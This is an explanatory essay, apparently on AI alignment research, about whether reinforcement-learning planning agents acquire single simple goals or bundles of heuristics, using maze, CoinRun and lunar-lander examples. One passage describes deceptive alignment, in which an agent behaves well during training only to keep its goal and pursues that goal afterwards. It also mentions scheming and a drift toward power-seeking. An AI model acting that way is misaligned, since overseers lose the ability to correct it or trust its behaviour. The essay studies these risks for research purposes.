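# Whether planning agents trained by reinforcement learn simple goals, and how to test for inner objectives from behaviour

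## What a planning agent is, and what it would mean for it to have a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment such as a video game or a simulated maze, and receives a numerical score that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some agents also plan, which means they work out where different actions would lead before choosing one. DeepMind's chess and Go programs are the best-known examples.

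The score determines which behaviour survives training, but we can't tell from it what the finished agent is aiming at, or whether "aiming" is the right word. If the target was always in the same place during training, an agent that heads for the target and an agent that heads for that place will get identical scores, and nobody will see the difference until the target moves. Planning makes this problem more serious, because an agent that can work out a route to the wrong place may get there reliably even in unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether such agents tend to end up with one simple goal, a bundle of habits, or whatever their training made easiest to learn.

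### Reinforcement learning in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. Nearly all of the field's basic vocabulary applies to this small task.

One attempt at one maze is an *episode*. It ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time, and the maze then resets, usually with different walls. Researchers call each layout a *level*. The *state* consists of the walls and the positions of the cheese and the mouse at a given moment. After every move the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which is +1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else. The fuller name "training reward" distinguishes this number from any standard the agent itself may apply.

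A *policy* is the agent's way of behaving, a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability for each possible action. The training algorithm looks for a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, cheese on the tenth move gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, while cheese on the twentieth gives about 0.14. The shortest route therefore gives the highest return, and "full reward" means that return.

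A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy. Squares near the cheese have higher values than squares at the bottom of a long dead end. Some agents also have a *model of the environment*, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. With a model, the mouse can discover that a passage is a dead end without walking down it.

### Agents with and without a planner

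A planning agent compares the predicted consequences of alternative actions before it acts. The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* illustrates this with two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One works through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome, while the other looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. Only the first plans, so planning is a property of the computation inside an agent, and a record of its moves may not reveal it. The post connects this contrast to a distinction in psychology between behaviour controlled by its expected consequences and habits triggered by a stimulus.

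A **model-free agent** learns a policy, a value function or both directly from experience, and its designers give it no model for looking ahead and no built-in step for comparing futures. A typical example is a neural network that takes a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each move. Such agents can still be very capable. A commenter on the same post points to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II without built-in search and yet looked fairly goal-directed, and concludes that habit and goal-direction are ends of a continuous spectrum.

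An **agent with a built-in planner** contains a search procedure that its designers wrote. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a tree search, as does its successor MuZero. For the mouse, a simple version would start from the current square and predict the result of each available move, then of each move after that, building a tree of possible routes. A value function learned in training would score how good it is to reach the position at the end of each branch, and the mouse would take the first step of the best-scoring branch.

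An **agent with a learned planner** has developed, through training, something that works like a search procedure, though its designers didn't build one in. This planner lies in the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, present the first evidence of such a planner from a network's internal workings. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. "Model-free" therefore describes what designers put into an agent, and training may add a planner. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* notes that researchers conventionally associate planning at the moment of decision with AlphaZero-style programs instead.

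### The training objective and the agent's own objective

The usual framework for asking about an agent's goal comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and sometimes the network it finds is an optimizer too. The paper calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the criterion that training applies, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The *mesa-objective*, also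 called the "learned goal" or "inner objective", is the criterion that the network applies when it chooses between outputs.

Two lines of mathematics show how the objectives can come apart:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy that follows from them. On the left, training keeps the weights whose policy scores highest on the training reward, O_base. On the right, the agent adopts the policy that scores highest on its own objective, O_mesa. The agent's objective affects the left-hand side only through the behaviour it produces, so two agents with different objectives but the same behaviour in training receive the same score.

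Many systems have no such objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so; a human designer did the searching. An observer could still describe the cap as if it were optimizing something, and for this looser notion they use the term *behavioural objective*, the objective that an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone. They assume that internal search gives an agent a coherent objective. Much of the later dispute is about whether search is necessary or sufficient for one, which they admit in a footnote is unclear.

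Suppose, for example, that a mouse has a built-in planner, and an engineer prints the scores its value function gives to the ends of the branches. If branches that end on the cheese score high wherever the cheese is, the mouse's evaluation favours cheese. If branches that end in one corner score high whether or not there is cheese in it, the evaluation favours the corner. For a model-free mouse, there is no obvious equivalent to print, and the mouse may not evaluate outcomes at all.

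### Four mice that earn full reward

Suppose the designers put the cheese in the top-left corner of every training maze but change the walls from episode to episode, so the mouse has to learn to find its way there. At least four quite different policies will do well.

- *Go to the cheese.* The mouse locates the cheese and takes the shortest route to it, as the designers intended.
- *Go to the corner.* The mouse takes the shortest route to the top-left square and pays no attention to the cheese.
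- *Seek whatever is scored.* The mouse tries to do whatever the training process rewards, and goes to the cheese because that is what has paid so far. An agent with this goal is a reward-seeker.
- *Follow local rules.* The mouse has learned a stock of heuristics, rules that link a kind of situation to an action without comparing outcomes: with this pattern of walls turn left, with that one go up, next to cheese step onto it.

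A mouse that follows a single local rule, such as "keep your right paw on the wall", will find the cheese in any maze whose walls are all connected, but usually by a long route, and discounting reduces the reward for long routes. To match the other mice, a rule-following mouse needs many rules, fitted to the wall patterns that training covers.

Textbooks often describe every reinforcement learning agent as a maximizer of reward, which makes it easy to confuse the reward-seeker with agents trained by reinforcement learning in general. A commenter on Hubinger's post *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposed calling any product of the training method an "RL-trained agent" and using "reward-maximizer" for an agent that has reward as its goal. All four mice are RL-trained agents, and one of them is a reward-maximizer.

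Differences appear when the designers move the cheese, and another appears if they also change what earns the reward, for example from eating cheese to ringing a bell.

| Policy | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese elsewhere, and a bell earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese |
| Go to the corner | Reaches the cheese | Ends in the empty corner | Ends in the empty corner |
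| Seek whatever is scored | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese, if it takes cheese to be what pays | Rings the bell, if it can find out about the change |
| Follow local rules | Reaches the cheese | Mostly drifts to the corner; eats cheese that it happens to pass; may get stuck among unfamiliar walls | The same as without the bell |

Moving the cheese separates the cheese-seeker from the corner-seeker, but it may not separate the cheese-seeker from the reward-seeker, because the reward-seeker's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the scoring. If it has only seen cheese in the corner, it may have concluded that reaching the corner is rewarded, and then it will behave just like the corner-seeker.

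If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze can't serve as a test, because a mouse seeking the cheese and a mouse seeking the corner will both run over it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) calls the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner split the *decision square*. The mouse in that study had been trained with cheese near the top-right corner, and the experimenters discarded mazes without a decision square.

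### Proxy goals, inductive bias and goal misgeneralisation

"Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal* because pursuing it leads to nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in training, but different behaviour elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by classifying levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly also does as well as possible on the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. (Their full definition uses a constant C to specify how far short.)

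Including a few training mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not stop an agent from learning to seek the corner. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the training mazes are of this kind. A perfect corner-seeker then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but how likely it is depends on something that the reward does not determine.

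*Inductive bias* is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that earn the same reward. It may come from an explicit penalty on large weights, from the network's architecture, or from how the training algorithm moves through the space of possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly every training method to have some bias towards simplicity, but say a bias towards fast computation would have the opposite effect, favouring ready-made heuristics over search. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger says that a network that searches for ways to reach an objective and one with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically throughout training, so inductive bias decides which of them emerges.

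When the bias favours the wrong goal, the result is *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for an agent that earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. For example, a mouse has misgeneralised its goal if it navigates a larger maze without a mistake but stops in an empty corner. If it bumps into walls in the larger maze, it has lost its capability instead.

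Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path τ through the new environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The left-hand expression is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function R, averaged over the possible reward functions. The right-hand expression is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed policy d with no goal, averaged over the possible devices. The weights η express how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward is low and, on average over the agent's paths, p_agt exceeds p_dev.

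This definition is behavioural. A mouse that follows a thousand local rules may well pass the test if the rules together take it to the corner every time, because "it wants the corner" describes its paths much more compactly than the rules do. Evidence of goal misgeneralisation is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a learned goal in the stricter sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

### Two senses of a "cross-episode" goal

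Arguments about planning agents often depend on whether their goals are "cross-episode", which can mean two things. A goal can be *shared across episodes*, so that the agent pursues the same outcome in every episode, whatever the maze looks like. The term can also refer to a *beyond-episode goal*, which concerns what happens after the current episode ends.

Suppose that pulling a lever in the maze adds three steps to the mouse's route now but puts the cheese closer in the next episode. A mouse may seek cheese in each of ten thousand mazes and never pull the lever, because it pursues only the cheese in its current maze. It has a shared goal but no beyond-episode goal. A mouse that pulls the lever to get later cheese has both. Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes a test of this kind, under the heading "cross-episodic objectives", in which an agent is given a way to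 raise its reward in the next episode and the experimenter measures how much the agent uses it.

The difference matters for what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well during training only so that training will not alter its goal, and then pursues that goal later. They list several conditions for this, including that the agent's objective extends across updates to its weights. Finding that an agent seeks the same thing in every maze does not show that it meets this condition.

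### Where the hypotheses part

On the simple-goal hypothesis, training tends to give a planning agent one simple goal, which it pursues in every episode. On the heuristics hypothesis, training produces many rules, each tied to a kind of situation, and any single goal is an observer's summary of them. On the salience hypothesis, an agent learns whichever goal its training data and architecture make easiest to pick up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent version of this view, in which conspicuous features of the training goal steer behaviour in new environments and goals from early in training can persist through later stages. They point out that developers now train the most advanced AI systems in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the system's values.

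The simple-goal and heuristics hypotheses differ on whether the agent uses the same evaluation of outcomes in every situation. Experimenters could test this by moving the cheese to fifty different squares. If the mouse has learned a single goal, that goal should account for nearly all of its choices, including those in mazes with unfamiliar walls. Under the heuristics hypothesis, the mouse's apparent target should change with the walls around it.

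The disagreement between the simple-goal and salience hypotheses is narrower, because both allow that the mouse may have exactly one goal. They differ over whether simplicity or salience determines which goal it learns. If simplicity does, the mouse should learn the same goal under many training set-ups, whereas if salience does, a brighter cheese or a different order of training stages could change the goal. Telling the two apart requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which goal the mouse learns. If "simple" only meant "what this network learns most readily", the two hypotheses would make the same predictions.

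A built-in planner complicates the dispute over heuristics. Its search needs a way to score the end of each branch, so the agent must evaluate outcomes. But training could still have filled the value function with local associations that don't track any single outcome, such as a high score for one pattern of walls and a low score for another. The mouse would then plan competently at every step, and we would have to examine its scores, rather than its choice of actions, to tell whether it has a goal.

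## The case that planning agents learn one simple goal

Training seems to favour networks that store what produces their behaviour in a compact form. A search procedure plus one goal is a compact way to store good behaviour for an enormous number of situations, because the agent can work out the details of each situation when it gets there. People who think planning agents learn one simple goal therefore expect a capable agent to contain one short description of what it pursues, and to pursue the same thing in every episode, though not necessarily what its designers wanted.

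### A planner as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single long maze. A network could solve it by storing every turn, but a longer maze would need a longer list. It could instead store a general method for finding a path through any maze, which takes up the same space however many turns there are. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve all mazes even though it was trained on only one.

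Suppose, for illustration, that a search routine takes 2,000 bits to describe, a goal takes 50, and a heuristic that covers one kind of situation takes 100. A planner, which needs the search routine and the goal, then takes 2,050 bits. A bundle of heuristics for 20 kinds of situation is slightly shorter, at 2,000 bits, but a bundle for 21 kinds is longer, at 2,100. The planner stays the same length as more kinds are added, so with 1,000 kinds the bundle is almost fifty times as long.

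The same arithmetic favours a single goal. A planner that stored a separate goal for each of 1,000 kinds of situation would need 52,000 bits, instead of the 2,050 needed with one goal.

The number of kinds of situation at which the planner becomes shorter depends heavily on the assumed description lengths. Heuristics can share parts, since every rule about a maze needs some way of recognising walls. If sharing reduces each extra heuristic to 10 bits, the planner becomes shorter only at 206 kinds of situation. In some tasks, the planner never becomes shorter. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, and that a classifier trained on random noise has no common structure to compress. By contrast, chess, shogi and Go have a vast number of positions, and one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them.

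Their second argument concerns variety, and it doesn't depend on a preference for short descriptions. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training supplies P bits in total. An agent that applies x bits of its own search in each situation costs f(x) bits to build, and training spreads what is left over N situations, each of which needs a different policy. The optimisation that reaches each situation is then

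(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term shrinks as N grows because the tuning done in training is split across all the situations, while the agent can apply all of its search to whichever one it is in. If, again with invented figures, P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², then with 10 situations the best agent uses 5 bits of search and gets nearly 1,000 bits of tuning for each situation. With 100 situations, the best mix is 50 bits of search and 75 bits of tuning for each, and with 200 the whole budget goes into building the search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. If situations have overlapping solutions, tuning for one also helps with others, and search has less of an advantage. Critics also doubt that gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, favours search procedures at all.

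Compression also affects which goal the agent learns. Many goals agree with the training reward in every training situation, and Hubinger and colleagues expect several of them to be simpler than the intended one. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who care about food and pain. Humans can sense food and pain fairly directly, but would have needed an inborn model of DNA to care about genetic fitness. Similarly, a mouse that seeks the top-left corner does not need to recognise cheese.

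These calculations all treat the search and the goal as separate parts. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this "clean" kind of goal-directedness with a messier kind, in which an agent's goals aren't clearly separate from the heuristics, tastes and habits of attention that also make it capable. He imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years, attached to a machine that reinforces every improvement in the stacking. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that the altruist would come to love well-stacked bricks, because some of the impulses that make someone good at stacking also make them care about it. Such an agent might plan well without having any 50-bit component that we could call its goal.

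### When the designers supply the search

If the designers write the search procedure themselves, the learner doesn't have to encode it. In the example above, the learner can then store either a 50-bit goal or a bundle of 100-bit heuristics, and the goal is shorter even if there is only one kind of situation. With a built-in planner, though, the bundle would consist of local scores for patterns of walls instead of rules for actions. Even if each score takes only 10 bits, the single goal is shorter once there are six kinds of situation. If the learner also had to encode the search, there would have to be 206. Carlsmith's worry about messy agents also has less force here, because training can't rewrite the designers' search code.

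Hubinger and colleagues discuss this arrangement as "hard-coded optimization", in which the learned part supplies only the objective. One advantage they see is that designers can train that part directly to predict the reward, so training corrects a bad prediction even when it happens to lead to good behaviour. But they add that the training data don't determine what the predictor will do in unfamiliar situations. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, a predictor that associates reward with the corner makes no errors for training to correct.

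The saving is largest when the search reaches the outcomes that matter. Suppose the mouse can look five moves ahead and the cheese is twenty moves away. No branch reaches the cheese, so the learned value function has to estimate which reachable square has the shortest open route to it. That requires knowledge of walls and dead ends, which may take far more than 50 bits to store and can consist of many local associations. The compression argument is therefore strongest for an agent that searches deeply, and weaker for one that relies mostly on its value function.

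### Simple goals and the space of networks

The argument needs a reason why gradient descent should lead to compact solutions. A goal's short description isn't enough, because gradient descent changes weights and doesn't operate on descriptions. StefanHex and Julian_R suggest a reason in the 2022 blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it ran an obstacle course with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and did not try to collect the coin. Both "go to the end" and "pick up the coin and go to the end" fit the training levels, but the first seems simpler. In another example, an agent collected apples for points and shields for protection against five monsters. In a longer test, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone, as if it had learned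 "collect shields and apples" rather than the more complicated "collect shields while there are monsters".

To explain why training might be more likely to produce the simpler goal, they picture a network with only three adjustable parameters, so each possible network is a point in three-dimensional space. The networks with a given goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter, and a line if it fixes two. Training that stops at the first good solution should be more likely to hit the surface than the line. In a network with billions of parameters, the effect could be very large. If each bit of a goal's description fixed one on-off parameter and left all the others free, a 50-bit goal would fill 1,024 times as much of the space as a 60-bit goal.

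StefanHex and Julian_R caution in a footnote that parameters encode a policy, not a goal. To connect the two, they assume that a simple goal generally allows a simple policy ("do what maximizes this goal"), while a complex goal has only complex policies.

The first half of that assumption is plausible for an agent that already has a planner. Without one, a simple goal may need a very complicated policy. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but a network that plays chess well without searching has to store a lot of chess knowledge. The second half can also fail. A mouse might have an elaborate goal that ranks twelve kinds of cheese, but train in mazes that only ever contain one kind. Going to the cheese is then optimal in every training maze, so a complex goal can have a simple policy in training. For a model-free agent, then, the volume argument supports a preference for simple policies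 but provides little evidence about goals.

StefanHex and Julian_R propose several experiments that they had no time to run. One is to train a few hundred copies of a network from random starting points and study how the solutions are distributed. Another is to disturb the weights of a trained network, retrain it briefly, and estimate how many independent directions the solutions spread out in. A larger region of solutions should have more of these directions and make the network harder to break, so experimenters could also delete parts of the network, or overwrite randomly chosen units with random values, and see whether the behaviour survives. StefanHex and Julian_R warn that this last test is very indirect, because many other properties of a network affect its result.

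*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a more direct tool, which efficiently estimates how much of the parameter space around a trained network gives nearly the same behaviour. One could apply it to a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse that earned the same reward in training. If the volume argument is right, training should more often produce the mouse with the larger region.

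The *volume hypothesis* is the general idea that good solutions are common because they fill large regions of the space of possible weights. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested it on small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values. They used a random-walk method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical network that classifies all the training images correctly does on new images, and compared this with networks trained by gradient descent. The networks trained by gradient descent did better, but their advantage generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300 and then 600. They conclude that the training algorithm's bias toward certain solutions dominates when data are scarce, and that the sizes of the regions matter more as data accumulate.

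This evidence moderately supports the mechanism, but it comes from systems without goals. The experiments also don't test the kind of generalisation that matters for the question about agents, because the new images came from the same source as the training images. A corner-seeking mouse also generalises well in that sense, since it reaches the cheese in every new maze that has cheese in the corner.

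### What "simple" measures

So far, a "simple" goal has meant either one with a short description or one that occupies a large region of parameter space. It can also mean one that a network learns quickly. A goal may be simple in one of these senses but not in another.

The length of a description depends on the language, so whether the corner is the simpler goal depends on the kind of system. A program that tracks coordinates can describe the top-left square with two numbers. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image, has no such list of coordinates, and recognising a yellow object wherever it appears may be simpler for it than locating the corner.

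Volume also depends on the architecture, but experimenters can at least estimate it. Pakman and colleagues review evidence linking volume to description length. When researchers set a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular input-output function falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. This link isn't guaranteed, and some ways of initialising a network weaken it.

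In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of a mouse agent without a built-in planner. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is low when nearly equivalent networks fill a large region of parameter space. The mouse looked for cheese in an empty 11 × 11 room. The cheese was in the top-left corner in a large share of the episodes and anywhere in the room in the rest. Training went through distinct stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it was. Then it took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if one of those paths allowed it. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the coefficient averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

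Their theory describes an idealised learner that weighs complexity against performance. After n episodes it prefers the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible, and λ is its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a complex policy eventually beats a simple one if it earns more. Suppose that going straight to the cheese earns 0.1 more per episode than going to the corner. With the complexities that Elliott and colleagues measured, the learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes. If the difference were 0.01, it would switch after about 250,000. (The reward differences are invented, and how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner is an open question.)

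The result supports a conditional preference for simplicity. Enough training will replace the simpler policy if it earns less reward. But if the cheese is in the corner in every episode, the two policies earn the same, and more training does not favour switching from the simpler one. StefanHex and Julian_R describe an example of the same pattern, in which an agent rewarded for chopping trees first chopped every tree it could. It later chopped only when more than six were standing, which let the forest grow back.

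Elliott and colleagues measured policies, so their figures don't show whether any of these mice had a goal. The mice's behaviour in the second stage fits the description "seeks the corner", but it also fits a small set of rules: go up or left, and don't step out of line with the cheese.

Ease of learning may be the measure closest to what training responds to. A commenter on StefanHex and Julian_R's post suspects that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the size of the regions where it could end up. *Prequential regret* is one way to quantify ease of learning. The learner predicts each new example before seeing the answer, and its regret is how much worse it does over the whole sequence than the finished network does on the same examples. A network that learns quickly has low regret. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this regret is an upper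 bound on the trained network's description length, so fast learning implies a short description.

That would help the simple-goal hypothesis if description length did not depend on the learner. But in the theorem, a trained network has a short description if this learning algorithm tends to produce it from this kind of data. A brighter cheese would then count as simpler if it were easier to learn about, and the simple-goal and salience hypotheses would become the same. Measuring description length in a fixed language, or estimating parameter volume before training, would keep the two hypotheses distinct.

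### Whether varied training forces a single goal

Thane Ruthenis, in the blog post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, argues that agents learn a single goal, without relying on compactness. A *wrapper-mind* is an agent whose decisions all serve one fixed goal in every context. Ruthenis imagines training that moves an agent between many complex environments, including entirely new ones. Any heuristic or proxy goal will diverge from the training reward in at least one of them, and training will then correct the agent. For example, training corrects a mouse that seeks corners once the cheese is somewhere else, and a mouse that seeks yellow objects once it meets a yellow ball. According to Ruthenis, only an agent that directly pursues whatever the reward measures would escape such corrections.

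A second step is meant to show that the agent will pursue no other goal. In some episodes resources are scarce or success is unlikely, and anything the agent puts into another goal reduces its reward. Training would remove other goals in proportion to how much they distract the agent. Ruthenis doesn't expect real training to finish this process, and accepts that agents go through a stage in which many context-bound motivations compete, but claims that training moves them towards a single goal.

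One critic in the comments objects that the argument is nearly a tautology. If an agent comes out of varied training with some other goal, a defender can always say that the training wasn't varied enough. The critic also separates the structure of an agent's motivation from its content. A clever wrapper-mind with a different goal could work out what training rewards and do it for strategic reasons, and training couldn't distinguish it from an agent that pursues the rewarded outcome for its own sake. This second objection weakens the claim that the goal will match the reward, but the agent could still have a single goal.

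Ruthenis replied with a version of the argument based on limited memory. In a sufficiently varied world, an agent can't store all the heuristics it needs, so it has to generate new ones. Ruthenis argued that the generator must be directed at the rewarded outcome and able to override older heuristics that have stopped working. The critic agreed that such a generator would be useful but saw no reason for it to control the agent. An agent with many context-specific motivations could use the generator in unfamiliar situations, store the new heuristic, and continue to act on those motivations.

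I think the critic has the stronger argument, because being able to pursue goals is different from having one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a goal-conditioned agent as a policy π(a | h; ψ), which chooses an action a based on the history h and a goal ψ given as input. Such an agent can be competent at a huge range of goals without having any of them permanently.

The input could also come from inside the agent, which complicates the compression argument. The planner with 1,000 separate goals described earlier needed 52,000 bits. A planner with a 300-bit routine that generates a goal to suit the situation would need only 2,300 bits, plus the bits for whatever the routine refers to. That is close to the 2,050 bits of the planner with one fixed goal, so compactness alone doesn't rule out goals that vary with the situation. If the routine generates "checkmate" in chess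 and "score more goals" in football, we could say that the agent has a single goal, winning. Whether "winning" is more than a label depends on which goals the routine generates in games unlike those in training.

### Values that become simpler over time

In Richard Ngo's *Value systematization*, an agent can start with many goals. Value systematization is the process by which it learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. In an AI system, being curious and wanting access to more tools might turn into a general pursuit of power.

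In this account, pressure towards simplicity favours one broad value that covers many cases, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping existing values as they are. He expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and data than brains and so have less need to simplify.

He also describes an opposite process, value concretization. An agent that values resources in general might be trained further in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money would then earn just as much reward, and the broader value could disappear if valuing money is simpler to represent. Pressure towards simplicity can therefore make a goal narrower as well as broader, depending on the training environment.

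Ruthenis disputes the mechanism, arguing that an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to switch to valuing W, a simple summary of them. At most it would use W as a shortcut and check now and then that X, Y and Z were still being satisfied. Ruthenis adds that the human cases mostly come from deliberate moral philosophy, which is nothing like gradient descent. Ngo replies that X, Y and Z are often too vague to keep unchanged. Two rules such as "don't lie" and "don't cause harm" give no answer when they conflict, and a capable agent would probably notice and repair parts of its thinking that don't make sense. This gives an agent a reason to settle conflicts between its values, but it could do so by adding exceptions case by case, without ever arriving at a single value.

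Ngo calls the idea very speculative and raises a difficulty that also applies to the compression argument. An agent represents its values with the same concepts it uses to predict the world, so a value is simple if those concepts make it easy to express. But acting on a simpler value may require more complicated strategies. For example, a utilitarian has to work out consequences that someone following a short list of rules can ignore. So simplifying an agent's values might not make the agent as a whole simpler, and Ngo thinks resolving this will take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

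## The case that agents learn many situation-bound heuristics instead

The compression argument is based on how much space a policy takes up and leaves out how much computation it takes to run. A search procedure is compact because it works out its answers on the spot, so it needs computation in every situation the agent meets. People who expect trained agents to be bundles of heuristics often start from this drawback. They think training strengthens whatever helped in the situations that came up, and they see nothing in the process that would make all the resulting heuristics serve one goal.

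### Search costs computation

In the blog post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions as such. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, and it ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs more than 3.5 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

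Human programmers like short programs because they want to save their own time. Gradient descent works under different constraints because it starts with a network of fixed size. Vendrov imagines one that can perform 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and has 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that give the best approximate policy within those limits. Leaving weights unused saves nothing, and any step used to compare candidates can't be used for anything else.

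Suppose a mouse has a 15-layer network and, for simplicity, that each layer can extend a search by one move. The network can then search at most 15 moves ahead, so it can't find cheese 40 moves away even if the search uses every layer. A rule such as "follow open corridors up and to the right" might need only three layers, and it will earn more reward if the cheese is usually in that direction. A network with millions of weights can store a long list of such rules.

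Vendrov uses the same point to question the comparison with evolution. A genome can hold little information, so evolution had to favour compact descriptions of brains, whereas modern networks usually have far more weights than they need.

Vendrov concedes that search may work better where there are few regularities to exploit, such as in randomised mazes. He uses "search" narrowly, for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target but doesn't search in this sense, and he allows that gradient descent may produce agents that work more like thermostats. So his argument counts more against learned planners than against learned goals.

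The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied in the comments that this covers only brute-force search. Wentworth uses "general search" to mean a procedure that takes a problem description and returns a plan for solving the problem. Efficient versions rarely list every action and check its consequences. They store the answers to smaller searches, or solve a simplified version of the problem first to find promising directions, and these tricks work on a very wide range of problems. The procedure can also call itself. If the cheese is behind a locked door, an agent can give "get the key" to the same procedure already working on "get the cheese". The network then stores one procedure and uses it many times.

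A recurrent network can reuse a procedure more easily than a network that processes its input in a single pass. It runs the same weights repeatedly, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the procedure for each use within one decision, as a single-pass network does.

Vendrov answered that people solving hard problems evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy, which he wouldn't call very search-like. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as search, but the substantive question is whether a network contains one procedure that takes the problem as an input. If it does, learned planners are more likely than Vendrov thinks. But that input can change from one moment to the next, so Wentworth's reply doesn't show that the planner would have a single permanent goal.

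Another commenter defended the compression argument by appealing to the volume of parameter space that simple behaviours fill. Vendrov's counterexample is a model consisting of a single square matrix of adjustable numbers. Some matrices map many different inputs to the same output, and one could call their behaviour simpler, but a randomly chosen matrix is almost certainly not one of them. A simple behaviour can therefore fill more space than any one complex behaviour and still be very unlikely, because there are so many complex ones.

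### Failing competently without an objective

If an agent has no objective, it may seem that it can't pursue the wrong one. Matthew Barnett's blog post *Malign generalization without internal search* describes how it could still fail in much the same way. In a simulated lunar lander, an agent fires thrusters to set a craft down on a landing pad. What makes a patch of ground the pad is that it lies between two flags, but the designers also paint it red throughout training. The agent may then end up with three rules:

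| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

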